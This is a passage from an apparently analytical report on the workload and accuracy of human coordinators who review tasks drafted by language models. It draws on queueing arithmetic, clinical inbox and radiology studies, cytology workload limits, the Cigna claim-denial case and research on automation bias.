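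The next table gives the long-run average number of tasks that one coordinator would leave unreviewed at the end of the day. It assumes that new tasks arise independently, with no Monday peak, and that the coordinator is never absent and can assess exactly 24 tasks a day.

| Share of review time in use | New tasks per day | Patients at the higher threshold | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19.2 | 464 | 0.5 |
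| 90% | 21.6 | 522 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 22.8 | 551 | 7 |
| 99% | 23.8 | 574 | 47 |

Raising the caseload by a tenth, from 522 patients to 574, makes the average backlog nearly twenty times as long. A backlog of 47 tasks is about two days' work, so a new task at the back of the queue would wait two days for review. The backlog would take well over a year to reach that average, so a pilot of a few weeks could easily miss the problem. Real backlogs would be longer at every caseload in the table, since tasks arrive in clusters and coordinators take holidays.

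Many teams will never see a backlog on the screen, because coordinators who feel they must clear the list by the end of the day can do so by spending less time on each task. The log will then show that the team is keeping up.

### How long doctors spend on their inboxes

Doctors have faced this problem for years with their electronic inboxes, which hold test results, patients' messages and notices from other departments. Hysong, Sawhney and colleagues held focus groups in 2009 at two US Department of Veterans Affairs medical centers for *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* (2011). One primary care provider estimated two to three minutes per alert and 60 to 70 alerts a day, or between two and three and a half hours, and said the schedule allowed no time for this. Another had counted 150 alerts on a seemingly regular day. These are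 two people's impressions, and some of the time may have been spent struggling with the software. One participant had only just learned, after eight years in the job, that the system could sort alerts by patient.

A study of record-system logs from 2012 suggests a faster pace. Primary care physicians in the study received 56.4 alerts a day and spent an estimated 49 minutes on them, according to Akbar, Mark and colleagues (2021), in *Physician Stress During Electronic Health Record Inbox Work*. That is about 52 seconds each. The focus group estimate could be higher because many alerts need only a glance, people remember the difficult ones, and logs may miss phone calls and thinking time away from the screen.

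Neither figure shows how long an alert should take to review. At 52 seconds per task, a coordinator would finish the list of 46 in 40 minutes, and a manager using that pace would conclude that the lower threshold left plenty of time. At 5 minutes per task, the same list would take nearly four hours. Whether the list looks manageable therefore depends on the review time chosen, and a reviewer who works several times faster may catch fewer errors.

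Inboxes have grown since then. Akbar and colleagues cite a later count of 77 notifications a day for primary care physicians. *Surprisingly Helpful* reports that faculty at one American institution estimated before the pandemic that they handled 390 inbox tasks a week in 20 hours. That is about three minutes a task, close to the estimate from the focus groups, though both figures are doctors' own estimates. Some faculty had moved to part-time work, with a substantial cut in pay, to make the load manageable.

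*National trends in oncology specialists' EHR inbox work, 2019-2022* found that cancer specialists received 127 messages a week in 2019 and 152 in 2022, a 19% increase. The paper appeared in 2025, but its counts end in April 2022, before language models were drafting much in clinical records. None of these inbox figures measures how many minutes an AI-generated task takes.

The inbox studies are more useful as a warning that unscheduled work can spill outside working hours. Akbar and colleagues followed 47 primary care physicians at a large medical group whose clinic hours were reserved for appointments. The physicians averaged 65 minutes of inbox work per working day. Seventeen did it mostly within working hours, 20 stayed on after hours to finish, and 10 did much of it in the evening or early morning. Total inbox time did not differ significantly between the groups, so a manager could not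 have told from daily totals who was working at night.

The 120 minutes in the example have to be protected time in coordinators' schedules, with no calls or visits booked. Managers can also check the logs for reviews done outside working hours. If coordinators clear the list only by working after hours, the caseload is too high even though no backlog appears.

### Staffing ratios from device clinics

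A manager may prefer to use a published staffing ratio instead of timing reviews. Cardiac device clinics have one, because their staff have long reviewed alerts and data from large groups of patients. An international expert consensus in 2023 called for at least 3.0 full-time staff, clinical and administrative combined, per 1,000 remotely monitored patients, or one for every 333. *Highlights from the 2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement on practical management* (Varma, 2023) notes that a high proportion of the consensus's new recommendations came from the experts' experience and not from formal studies. A Japanese *Expert Consensus Statement* also graded its recommendations, including those on staffing, by agreement among its writing team.

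A single ratio also ignores large differences between patients. In Seiler and colleagues' study, a patient with a pacemaker or defibrillator needed 1.6 to 2.4 hours of staff time a year, including clinic visits. A patient with an implanted heart monitor needed 7.7 to 9.3 hours, mainly because these monitors sent 36 to 39 transmissions a year, while the other devices sent 4 to 6. Phone calls, connection problems and similar work added about 17 minutes per patient.

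The study's conversion implies about 1,885 hours a year for a full-time post. At that rate, 1,000 patients with pacemakers or defibrillators would need 1.0 to 1.4 staff, and 1,000 patients with heart monitors would need 4.2 to 5.1. The recommended 3.0 would be more than enough for a clinic with only pacemaker and defibrillator patients, but far too few for one with only heart monitor patients. Coordinators' workloads vary in the same way, since 400 patients who each generate a task every week produce about four times as many tasks as 400 who each generate one every month.

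Evidence that better staffing improves results is limited. *Strategies to enhance remote monitoring adherence among patients* surveyed device clinics in the Veterans Affairs system and compared those that kept most of their patients connected with those that did not. The high-performing clinics had 5.5 full-time staff per 1,000 patients, and the weakest had 1.9. Across the clinics, staffing correlated moderately with patients' adherence to monitoring (0.53).

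More staff plausibly help, because someone has to phone patients whose monitors have stopped transmitting. Eight of nine respondents from high-performing clinics said they made these calls within three months, compared with 7 of 15 from the others. But the survey was small, and well-run clinics may be better at both winning funding and keeping patients connected. The survey also measured whether patients stayed connected, which does not show that anyone reviewed their data well or that the patients lived longer.

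Device clinics are only a rough comparison for coordinators, because clinic staff review signals from a known set of devices, while a coordinator's list may mix overdue scans, missed appointments and laboratory results. A local timing study of a few dozen tasks would be a better basis for a caseload than any of these ratios. But Varma reports that clinics should respond to the most serious alerts within one working day, and that standard is worth copying. A coordination team that sets a similar limit for its urgent tasks can calculate in advance how much spare capacity it needs.

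### When reviewers see too few tasks

Caseloads can also be too low for reviewers to stay in practice. *Use of CIED Generated Heart Failure Risk Score (HFRS) Alerts* (Garner, Lunt and colleagues, 2022) describes a program in Liverpool, England, that used data from implanted heart devices to warn of worsening heart failure. When a patient's risk score became high, the hospital forwarded the alert to a community heart failure team, which phoned the patient and decided what to do. Over two years the program produced 367 high-risk alerts from 188 patients. Forty community nurses and one specialist nurse at the hospital shared the work, an average of fewer than five alerts per nurse per year.

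The workload was light, but some nurses felt they had become unfamiliar with the procedure despite continuing training and support, and there was a general reluctance to use the device data. A nurse who receives an alert only every few months has to remember how to log in, what the score means and which questions to ask, while a patient may be deteriorating.

The average probably overstates how much practice the community nurses had. Only 24% of the patients were under active follow-up by a community team, and the specialist nurse contacted the rest. If alerts were spread evenly among patients, each community nurse would have received about one a year and the specialist nurse about 140.

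Garner and colleagues suggest having the teams look at low- and medium-risk alerts without acting on them, or holding a monthly online meeting about high-risk cases. They cite earlier research in which a tenth of alerts were high-risk. On that basis, looking at every alert would mean about 45 a year for each nurse, or less than one a week, which would take little time.

Another option is to give the work to fewer people. Four nurses sharing all the Liverpool alerts would each have handled about 46 real ones a year, enough to keep the procedure familiar. But they would have known fewer of the patients, the same difficulty faced by the nurse covering for colleagues in Quebec, and a single absence would have removed a quarter of the team.

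## How accuracy changes when reviewers work faster

Coordinators who halve their review time to clear a long list will probably accept more wrong tasks and dismiss more needed ones. The evidence on how much accuracy they lose comes from other people who check items one after another: radiologists, pharmacists, laboratory staff who screen cervical smears, and doctors who review insurance claims.

### Pace, volume and hours

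A heavier workload can mean less time per item, more items per shift or more hours of work, and studies often mix the three. Suppose a coordinator's list doubles from 24 tasks to 48. The coordinator can still finish in two hours by cutting the time per task from 5 minutes to 2.5, or can keep spending 5 minutes per task and work for four hours. The first option risks haste and the second tiredness, but a study that counted only tasks per day would record the same workload for both.

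A daily count of radiology scans, or a limit based on one, means little without the hours worked. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites research in which errors rose significantly when radiologists read more than 20 CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis in a day. In the paper's own survey of 35 radiologists in the south of France, 80% read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift. Twenty scans allow 24 minutes each over eight hours, but only 12 minutes each over four.

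### Reading scans at double speed

Evgeniya Sokolovskaya, Tejas Shinde and colleagues tested the effect of reading speed in a small experiment in 2015. They took 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis from a teaching hospital and sorted them into four levels of difficulty. They measured how long each of five attending radiologists usually took to report a scan, then randomly assigned each radiologist 12 scans to read at their usual speed and another 12, of similar difficulty, to read twice as fast.

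The five radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 scans (10%) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (27%) at double speed, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.032). Four of the five did worse at double speed.

Over a day's work, major misses increase by more than these rates suggest, because faster readers also get through more scans. In the time the radiologists needed for 60 scans at their normal pace, they could have read 120 at double speed. At the rates in the experiment, they would have made about 32 major misses instead of 6. A manager who counted only finished scans would see output double but would not see that major misses per hour had risen more than fivefold.

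The direction of the result is believable, but its size is very uncertain. Based on the counts alone, the true increase could be between 3 and 30 percentage points, and even that range treats the 60 readings as independent when they came from only five people. The radiologists also knew when they were working under time pressure. In an interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several centers, with a mix of cases closer to ordinary work. She also wanted to know the effects of keeping up the faster pace for a long time, which 12 scans cannot show.

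Two other results differ somewhat from this one. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the rate of examinations raises the risk of omissions by 25%, whereas major misses in the experiment rose by 167%. In earlier work, Edwards and colleagues asked 14 radiologists to report 90 images in three batches, each at a different speed. Nearly all could report in half their original time, though they said they could not have kept it up. They also raised fewer false alarms under pressure. This could reflect sharper judgment, but it could also be because readers who look less closely report fewer findings.

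In Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin reasonably object that many studies of reading speed and accuracy use a few radiologists and a limited number of scans, which is acceptable in a pilot but a poor basis for claims about all radiologists. They also question the assumption that slower radiologists are the careful ones. Sokolovskaya's experiment partly avoids this problem because it compared each radiologist's faster readings with those at their normal pace. However, it tested no speeds between normal and double, so it cannot show where accuracy starts to fall.

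Some of the steps in checking a task are similar to searching an image. A coordinator searches the record for a reason not to act, or for a booking that a colleague has already made, without knowing whether either is there, and can stop at any point. Working faster probably does the most harm in these steps. Confirming the patient's name, by contrast, is quick, and it is clear when the check is finished.

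### Volume and error in ordinary radiology work

Studies of everyday work avoid the artificial setting, but researchers can't control what varies. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* describes a study of brain and spine imaging that linked errors to busier shifts. The researchers separated perceptual errors, where the radiologist did not see the abnormality, from interpretive errors, where the radiologist saw it but misjudged it. Shifts with perceptual errors had an average volume of 49.5, compared with 43.3 for shifts with interpretive errors.

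On the busiest shifts, the radiologists seem to have overlooked findings more often than they misjudged them. The equivalent for a coordinator would be missing a note in the record that the patient has refused the test, rather than reading it and drawing the wrong conclusion. The result does not separate the effect of pace from that of long hours, though, because a busy shift may be fast, long or both.

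A comparison of individual scans found no sign that errors came from quick reading. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, radiologists spent an average of 25.8 minutes on CT examinations that turned out to contain a discrepancy and 25.0 minutes on control examinations. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. The samples were small (27 CT and 30 X-ray examinations), and CT times varied so widely that a difference of several minutes could have gone unnoticed.

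Even in a large sample, such a comparison would miss the harm from haste, because difficult scans take longer and are easier to get wrong. If radiologists slow down for them, the scans with errors will have long reporting times, although the radiologists might have made fewer errors with even more time. The same would happen in a coordination team's logs, so a manager who found that wrong decisions took as long as right ones could not conclude that speed was harmless.

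Evidence on time of day is no clearer. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* cites studies in which reports contained more errors on night shifts, especially after midnight. But *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, which examined 1,006 X-rays with 67 missed findings and 32 false ones, found no significant difference between morning, evening and night shifts. The mix of cases also changed over the day, with subtle findings most common between 3 and 4 p.m. Time of day is also only a rough guide to fatigue, since a radiologist reading at 1 a.m. may be two or ten hours into a shift.

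### Pharmacists who verify orders

Hospital pharmacists do a job closer to the coordinator's. Someone else proposes an action for a named patient, and the pharmacist compares it with the record before it goes ahead. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, the pharmacist checks each order's dose, route, frequency and duration, and compares the order with the patient's kidney function, age, sex, weight, allergies and other medicines. Inspectors of American hospitals expect pharmacists to review every order in advance, with few exceptions, such as when a critically ill patient cannot wait. Prescribers therefore determine how many orders pharmacists have to keep up with.

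In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a survey in Nebraska, a third of pharmacists said they had been involved in an error in the previous six months, and about half had seen an error or a near miss. They attributed most of the problems to workload, which made them rush and skip proper checks. One pharmacist wrote that the team caught errors every day but could not recall any that had reached a patient in the past six months, and credited this to the workload having become manageable.

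These accounts are plausible, but they give no error rate for any number of orders per shift. The survey also covered all kinds of pharmacist errors, not just those in verifying hospital orders. In addition, pharmacists can recall only the errors that somebody noticed, and rushed checks let errors go unnoticed. A hospital could measure the effect of workload better by having a second pharmacist recheck a random sample of orders and comparing the errors found with the number of orders verified in each shift.

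### A legal limit on speed: cervical smears

Cervical screening has gone further than any of these fields in limiting workload. A cytotechnologist, a laboratory worker trained to recognise abnormal cells, examines each slide under a microscope. American federal law allows one person at most 100 slides in any 24 hours, wherever they work, and requires those 100 to be spread over at least eight hours. The limit falls in proportion for a shorter day, so someone who screens for four hours may examine at most 50.

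The rules also make 100 slides a maximum, which laboratories must not use as a performance target. *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012) explains that the laboratory's technical supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener, based on that person's performance, and reassess it every six months. The limit might be 90 slides a day for a good screener and 50 for a new one.

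Counting slides became more complicated after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first of two semi-automated systems in 2003. The software examines an image of the slide and selects the fields, or small areas, most likely to contain abnormal cells. The cytotechnologist looks at those fields. If they show nothing abnormal and the sample is adequate, the slide is reported as negative and nobody looks at the rest of it. If something looks abnormal, or the software fails to select any fields, the cytotechnologist examines the whole slide.

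Laboratories counted these slides inconsistently, so the FDA issued a standard method in 2010. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016) gives the weights and the corresponding minutes.

| Review | Counts as | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Selected fields only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 |
| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 |

If a screener views the selected fields on every slide and then fully examines a share *r* of the slides, each slide counts as 0.5 + *r* on average toward the legal limit. The daily maximum is therefore 100 ÷ (0.5 + *r*) slides, which is about 167 when one slide in ten needs full examination and 125 when three in ten do.

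The minutes in the table were calculated by dividing an eight-hour day by 100 slides, not measured. Gutierrez notes that the limit of 100 is based on expert consensus. The studies that supported the machines' approval recorded hours worked and slides reviewed each day but didn't time individual slides. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later collected times from 102 cytotechnologists. For slides that needed only a full manual examination, the median times were consistent with a limit of about 100. If regulators used the slower 75th percentile times instead, the limit might have to change.

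Gutierrez also outlined personal weights. Each screener would start with the median times, and the machine would update them from that person's performance over the previous two to four weeks, possibly within a fixed range. This would suit individuals better than a single number. But if "performance" means speed, a screener who began to rush would get lower weights and then more slides. Any rule that sets a coordinator's caseload from recent review times has the same flaw.

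Cytology experts have long regarded the federal maximum as too high. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, a comment to federal advisers, Gill (2012) wrote that almost any limit below 100 manual slides, or below the 200 or 170 then allowed for machine-imaged slides, would be an improvement, but that changing the numbers would not be enough. Recommendations in CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, set an average of no more than 70 slides a day, counted using the FDA's weights. In an eight-hour day with an hour of breaks, that allows 6 minutes for a full slide.

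Laboratories have no reliable figure for how many abnormal slides a screener misses when reviewing 50, 70 or 100 a day. The lower recommendation is therefore a sensible precaution, but nobody can claim that accuracy holds up to 70 slides and fails at 71. Keeping every screener under the legal maximum of 100 is even weaker evidence of accuracy, because it shows only that the laboratory obeys the law.

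The count also depends on which hours are included. Roberson (2012) asked regulators to separate screening time from data entry and rest breaks, pointing out that the 100-slide rule predates much of the data entry that screeners now do. The Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026) gives a formula for laboratories regulated by New York State that excludes breaks and other duties and allows 80 slides per eight hours of examination. A screener who spends six hours at the microscope could examine up to 60 slides under that formula.

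Coordinators could use the weighting more safely than the numbers. A task drafted by a language model often comes with the passage that supports it. Reading only that passage is like looking at the selected fields, because it takes less time than opening the full record but cannot show a later note that the software left out. A team could count the two kinds of review separately, using its own measured times, instead of counting every closed task as one unit. It would also have to decide which tasks always need the full record.

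### Cigna and 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a process at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, in which the human check seemed to take almost no time. The system, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), used a list of tests and procedures with the diagnoses for which Cigna considered each one necessary. When a doctor sent a bill, software checked its procedure and diagnosis codes against the list. Cigna paid matching claims automatically and sent the others to a medical director, a doctor it employed, for denial.

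According to former employees, the medical directors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. ProPublica later described the source of that figure as internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked.

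The 1.2 seconds is an average over denied claims, so a doctor may occasionally have opened a file, but the average limits how often this can have happened. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. If the doctors had spent all of those hours on 5-minute reviews, they would have reviewed 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total, and would have had no time left to sign the rest.

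A second figure leads to the same conclusion without relying on the average. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If the director worked 40 eight-hour days and had no other duties, that leaves less than 10 seconds per claim.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Cigna (2023) stated that the software was "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm" and that it reviewed bills only after treatment. In a longer reply, Cigna said that PxDx covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked. It added that doctors could appeal a denied claim or resubmit it with a different diagnosis code, and that medical directors reviewed the claims whose codes did not match. That last statement is hard to reconcile with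 a review time of 1.2 seconds, unless reviewing a claim means confirming that two codes differ. ProPublica later listed four objections that Cigna had raised after publication, none of which concerned the timing.

RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* makes the fair point in Cigna's defense that insurers, including Medicare, commonly tie coverage of a test to particular diagnoses. It also objects that ProPublica did not report which diagnosis codes accompanied its main example, a vitamin D test. If comparing codes is enough to decide a claim, a doctor's signature adds nothing, and the insurer could openly say that software makes the decision.

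But the codes did not settle that case. The patient turned out to be deficient in vitamin D, and after Cigna upheld its denial on a first appeal, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test necessary. One case cannot show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and neither would appeals, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. The timing is strong evidence about whether doctors examined the claims, but it provides almost no evidence about the error rate.

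Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The plan required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because doctors controlled the software. The judge rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (quoted in Hilton, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, 2025).

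Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that a judge allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to proceed. The judge removed three plaintiffs from those claims after Cigna submitted evidence that PxDx had not handled their bills. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' health claims had broken federal benefits law. The ruling concerned whether the plaintiffs had alleged enough to continue, so it did not establish how the doctors had worked.

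The case has not yet reached a verdict. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). A similar class action, *Snyder*, was under way in Connecticut. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the California plaintiffs asked the court on October 30, 2026, to let them represent a class of 3 million people. An earlier scheduling order set the trial for November 30, 2027.

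### A minimum credible time for coordinators

The arithmetic applied to the Cigna denials also works for a task list. A manager can ask experienced coordinators to do only the unavoidable steps as fast as they can: open the record, find what triggered the task, look for an existing booking and record a decision. If nobody can do this in less than 40 seconds, that is the minimum credible time for this kind of task. A proper review takes much longer, and the minimum is only for identifying reviews that cannot have taken place.

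Suppose a coordinator clears 46 tasks in 15 minutes. At 40 seconds each, 15 minutes is enough for 22 tasks, so at least 24 were not assessed in that session. The manager can work this out from the session total without identifying the unassessed tasks. The total is also harder to misread than the times logged for individual tasks, because some software records a decision only when the coordinator saves a whole batch.

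Some fast reviews have innocent explanations, which the manager should rule out first. A coordinator who spoke to a patient that morning may already know the answer and need only a few seconds. Some tasks also take less time to review, such as a call to someone whose record opens with a notice of death. The manager should therefore set a minimum review time for each kind of task and check whether the coordinator had already opened the record that day.

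Meeting the minimum review time is weak evidence of a careful review, because a coordinator can leave a record open for 41 seconds while answering the phone. If managers publish the minimum or reward people for staying just above it, the minimum will become the kind of performance target that the cervical screening rules forbid.

None of this evidence establishes a safe number of tasks per day. Review times in these fields range from about a minute for an X-ray to 25 minutes for a CT scan, and the experiment on doubled speed involved five people. A team could measure its own trade-off between speed and accuracy by having a colleague recheck samples of decisions made at two speeds, but the samples need to be large when errors are uncommon. To detect a rise in wrong decisions from 2% to 4% with reasonable confidence, the colleague would have to recheck about 1,100 decisions at each speed, which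 would take more than 180 hours in total at 5 minutes per decision.

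## Why wrong tasks pass when most tasks are right

Coordinators can let wrong tasks through even when they have enough time to check them. Most tasks on a list drafted by a language model may be right, and two tendencies make it difficult to find the few that are not. People tend to miss targets more often when the targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). They also tend to accept a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, in place of their own check (automation bias).

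### Forty drafted tasks a day

If six coordinators each receive 40 drafted tasks a day and 5% of the tasks are wrong, each coordinator has about two wrong tasks out of 40, and the team has about 12 out of 240.

Wrong tasks accepted per day = tasks × share wrong × (1 − share caught)

If the coordinators catch 90% of the wrong tasks, 1.2 a day get through across the team, or 300 over 250 working days. If they catch 50%, 6 a day get through, or 1,500 over the same period.

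The acceptance rate changes little with the share of errors coordinators catch. If 5% of tasks are wrong and coordinators accept every right one, they accept 95.5% of the list when they catch 90% of the errors and 97.5% when they catch half.

The 5% is a realistic assumption. In 2024, researchers at Mass General Brigham judged 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to patients unsafe to send unedited, though newer models may do better. The workload is also heavy, since 40 reviews at 5 minutes each take 200 minutes, well over the 120 minutes a day in the earlier staffing example.

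### How rarity changes a search

A coordinator checking a task has to decide how much doubt justifies changing or dismissing it, which psychologists call the criterion, and when to stop looking. Both decisions shift when errors are rare.

Suppose a task looks slightly odd because the draft has a scan in March and the record has a follow-up visit in May. Suppose 60% of wrong tasks and 10% of right ones have a mismatch like this. A task with the mismatch would be wrong 86% of the time if half of all tasks were wrong, but only 24% of the time if 5% were. At the lower rate, a coordinator who lets the mismatch pass will be right about three times in four, and will reasonably start to require stronger evidence before stepping in. The coordinator can still tell right tasks from wrong ones as well as before, but raises fewer false alarms and misses more errors.

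Coordinators also begin to spend less time searching each record for errors. When 5% of tasks are wrong, more than a third of all runs of 20 tasks contain no error, so coordinators repeatedly search a whole record and find nothing. Stopping a little early makes no difference for most tasks, and when it does cause a coordinator to miss an error, they may never hear about it.

Lapses of attention do not fully explain the effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that in older vigilance experiments, signals appeared only briefly, so people could miss one by looking away. A mammogram, like a drafted task, stays on the screen until the reader moves on, yet people still miss more targets when targets are rare.

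### The mammography experiment

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on radiologists during their normal work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms under fictitious names, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the screening work of a large American hospital. Each went to one of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were tests. Normally about 0.3% of the screening cases had cancer, and the added cases raised this only to about 1%. No radiologist reported recognising an added case.

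Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours. They knew this was a study, and half the cases had cancer.

| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Study session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant. The difference in false alarms was not, but it went in the direction a shift in the criterion would produce. The 15 cancers missed during normal work were visible. In the study session, seven of them were found by all six radiologists, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

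The clinic and the study session differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should have tried harder when they believed the patients were real. That is a fair argument about motivation, but interruptions and competing work may also have raised the miss rate in the clinic. Isolating the effect of prevalence would have required radiologists to read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory, which the researchers considered prohibitive. The 30% miss rate in the clinic comes from one reading of each of 50 cancers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%.

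When coordinators review a drafted list, the rare item they need to catch is a wrong task. If 5% of tasks were wrong, that rate would be higher than the cancer rate in the clinic and much lower than the rate in the study session, so the experiment suggests the direction of the effect but not its size. On a list based on risk scores, the rare item is often the needed task, and the same shift would make coordinators more likely to dismiss it.

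### Accepting what is wrong and overlooking what is missing

Rare errors are hard to find whoever made them, and automation bias adds to the problem when a machine has done the work. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides this bias into commission errors, in which clinicians follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because the software did not prompt them. A coordinator who books a scan on the draft list, although the record shows that the patient has refused it, makes a commission error. If the discharge summary asks for a kidney test before a scan and the draft leaves the test out, a coordinator who books only the scan makes an omission error.

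Omissions may be the software's more common fault. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI-generated summaries of patients' records. When a summary was inaccurate, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. But most experiments on automation bias have tested commission errors, probably because planting a wrong answer is easier than measuring what a reader failed to notice.

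Wrong AI advice affects doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even when they have been trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis and were given six written cases to diagnose. Consulting ChatGPT's recommendations was optional, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who saw only correct advice. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

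This difference may reflect the loss of correct advice as well as automation bias, because the comparison group had correct advice on all six cases. A physician who spotted every planted error and worked those cases out alone might still have scored lower than that group. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger gap between correct and wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every mammogram came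 with a suggestion, so this experiment also had no unaided readings for comparison.

Wrong AI advice can mislead nurses too. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) cites a study in which 223 physicians and nurses judged whether moisture had damaged the skin around wounds. Correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about ten, and wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy. Participants with more work experience were better at resisting wrong advice.

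Other studies found much less harm than the mammogram experiment. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a crossover trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its error in 12 of those. They may have made some of the other 108 mistakes without the AI, so they did not necessarily catch them all. One likely reason for the lower harm is that pathologists have to examine the tissue anyway, whereas a coordinator can approve a task without opening the record.

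*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also found no sign of uncritical copying in real consultations. A statistical classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the study did not test what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong.

### Twenty physicians and 18 drafted replies

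In all of these experiments, clinicians made a diagnosis or gave a rating. Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a task much closer to a coordinator's, in which primary care physicians decided whether a draft was fit to send. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the simulation, in which 20 physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians could edit each draft before sending it, and the researchers checked whether the edits had removed the errors.

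On average, the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the four wrong drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each wrong draft, and only one corrected all four. According to the medical reference service epocrates, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the wrong drafts unedited.

For each wrong draft, 7 to 9 physicians left the text unedited, while 13 to 15 failed to correct the error. Between four and eight physicians per draft must therefore have edited the text and left the error in. They may have only changed the tone or added a sentence. A coordination team that counts edited tasks as checked would miss errors left in this way.

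In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 80% that they reduced mental workload and 75% that they were safe to use. The same physicians had missed most of the errors, so staff satisfaction is poor evidence that a review works.

If coordinators missed two-thirds of the 12 wrong tasks in the example, 8 a day would get through. The real number could be higher, because 22% of the drafts in the simulation were wrong, which made errors much easier to come across than they would be at 5%. It could also be lower, because no real patient was waiting for the reply. The result also depends heavily on how difficult four particular errors were to spot.

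Clinicians also treat drafts differently in live care. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined record-system logs for 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. A clinician who dislikes a draft can ignore it and write their own reply, so many wrong drafts may never reach a patient. Coordinators have less freedom to ignore a task, because it stays open until they act on it.

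### When a more accurate system passes more errors

Suppose the vendor updates the model and the share of wrong tasks falls from 5% to 2%. The team now receives 4.8 wrong tasks a day instead of 12. The table shows how many get through at different levels of checking.

| Share of tasks wrong | Wrong tasks a day | Accepted if 90% caught | Accepted if 75% caught | Accepted if 50% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
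| 5% | 12 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 2% | 4.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

If an update cuts the share of wrong tasks from 5% to 2%, but coordinators go from catching 90% of the errors to catching 50%, twice as many wrong tasks get through (10 per 1,000 tasks instead of 5). Fewer get through than before only if coordinators still catch more than 75% of the errors. If the update cut the share of wrong tasks to 1%, they would need to catch more than 50%.

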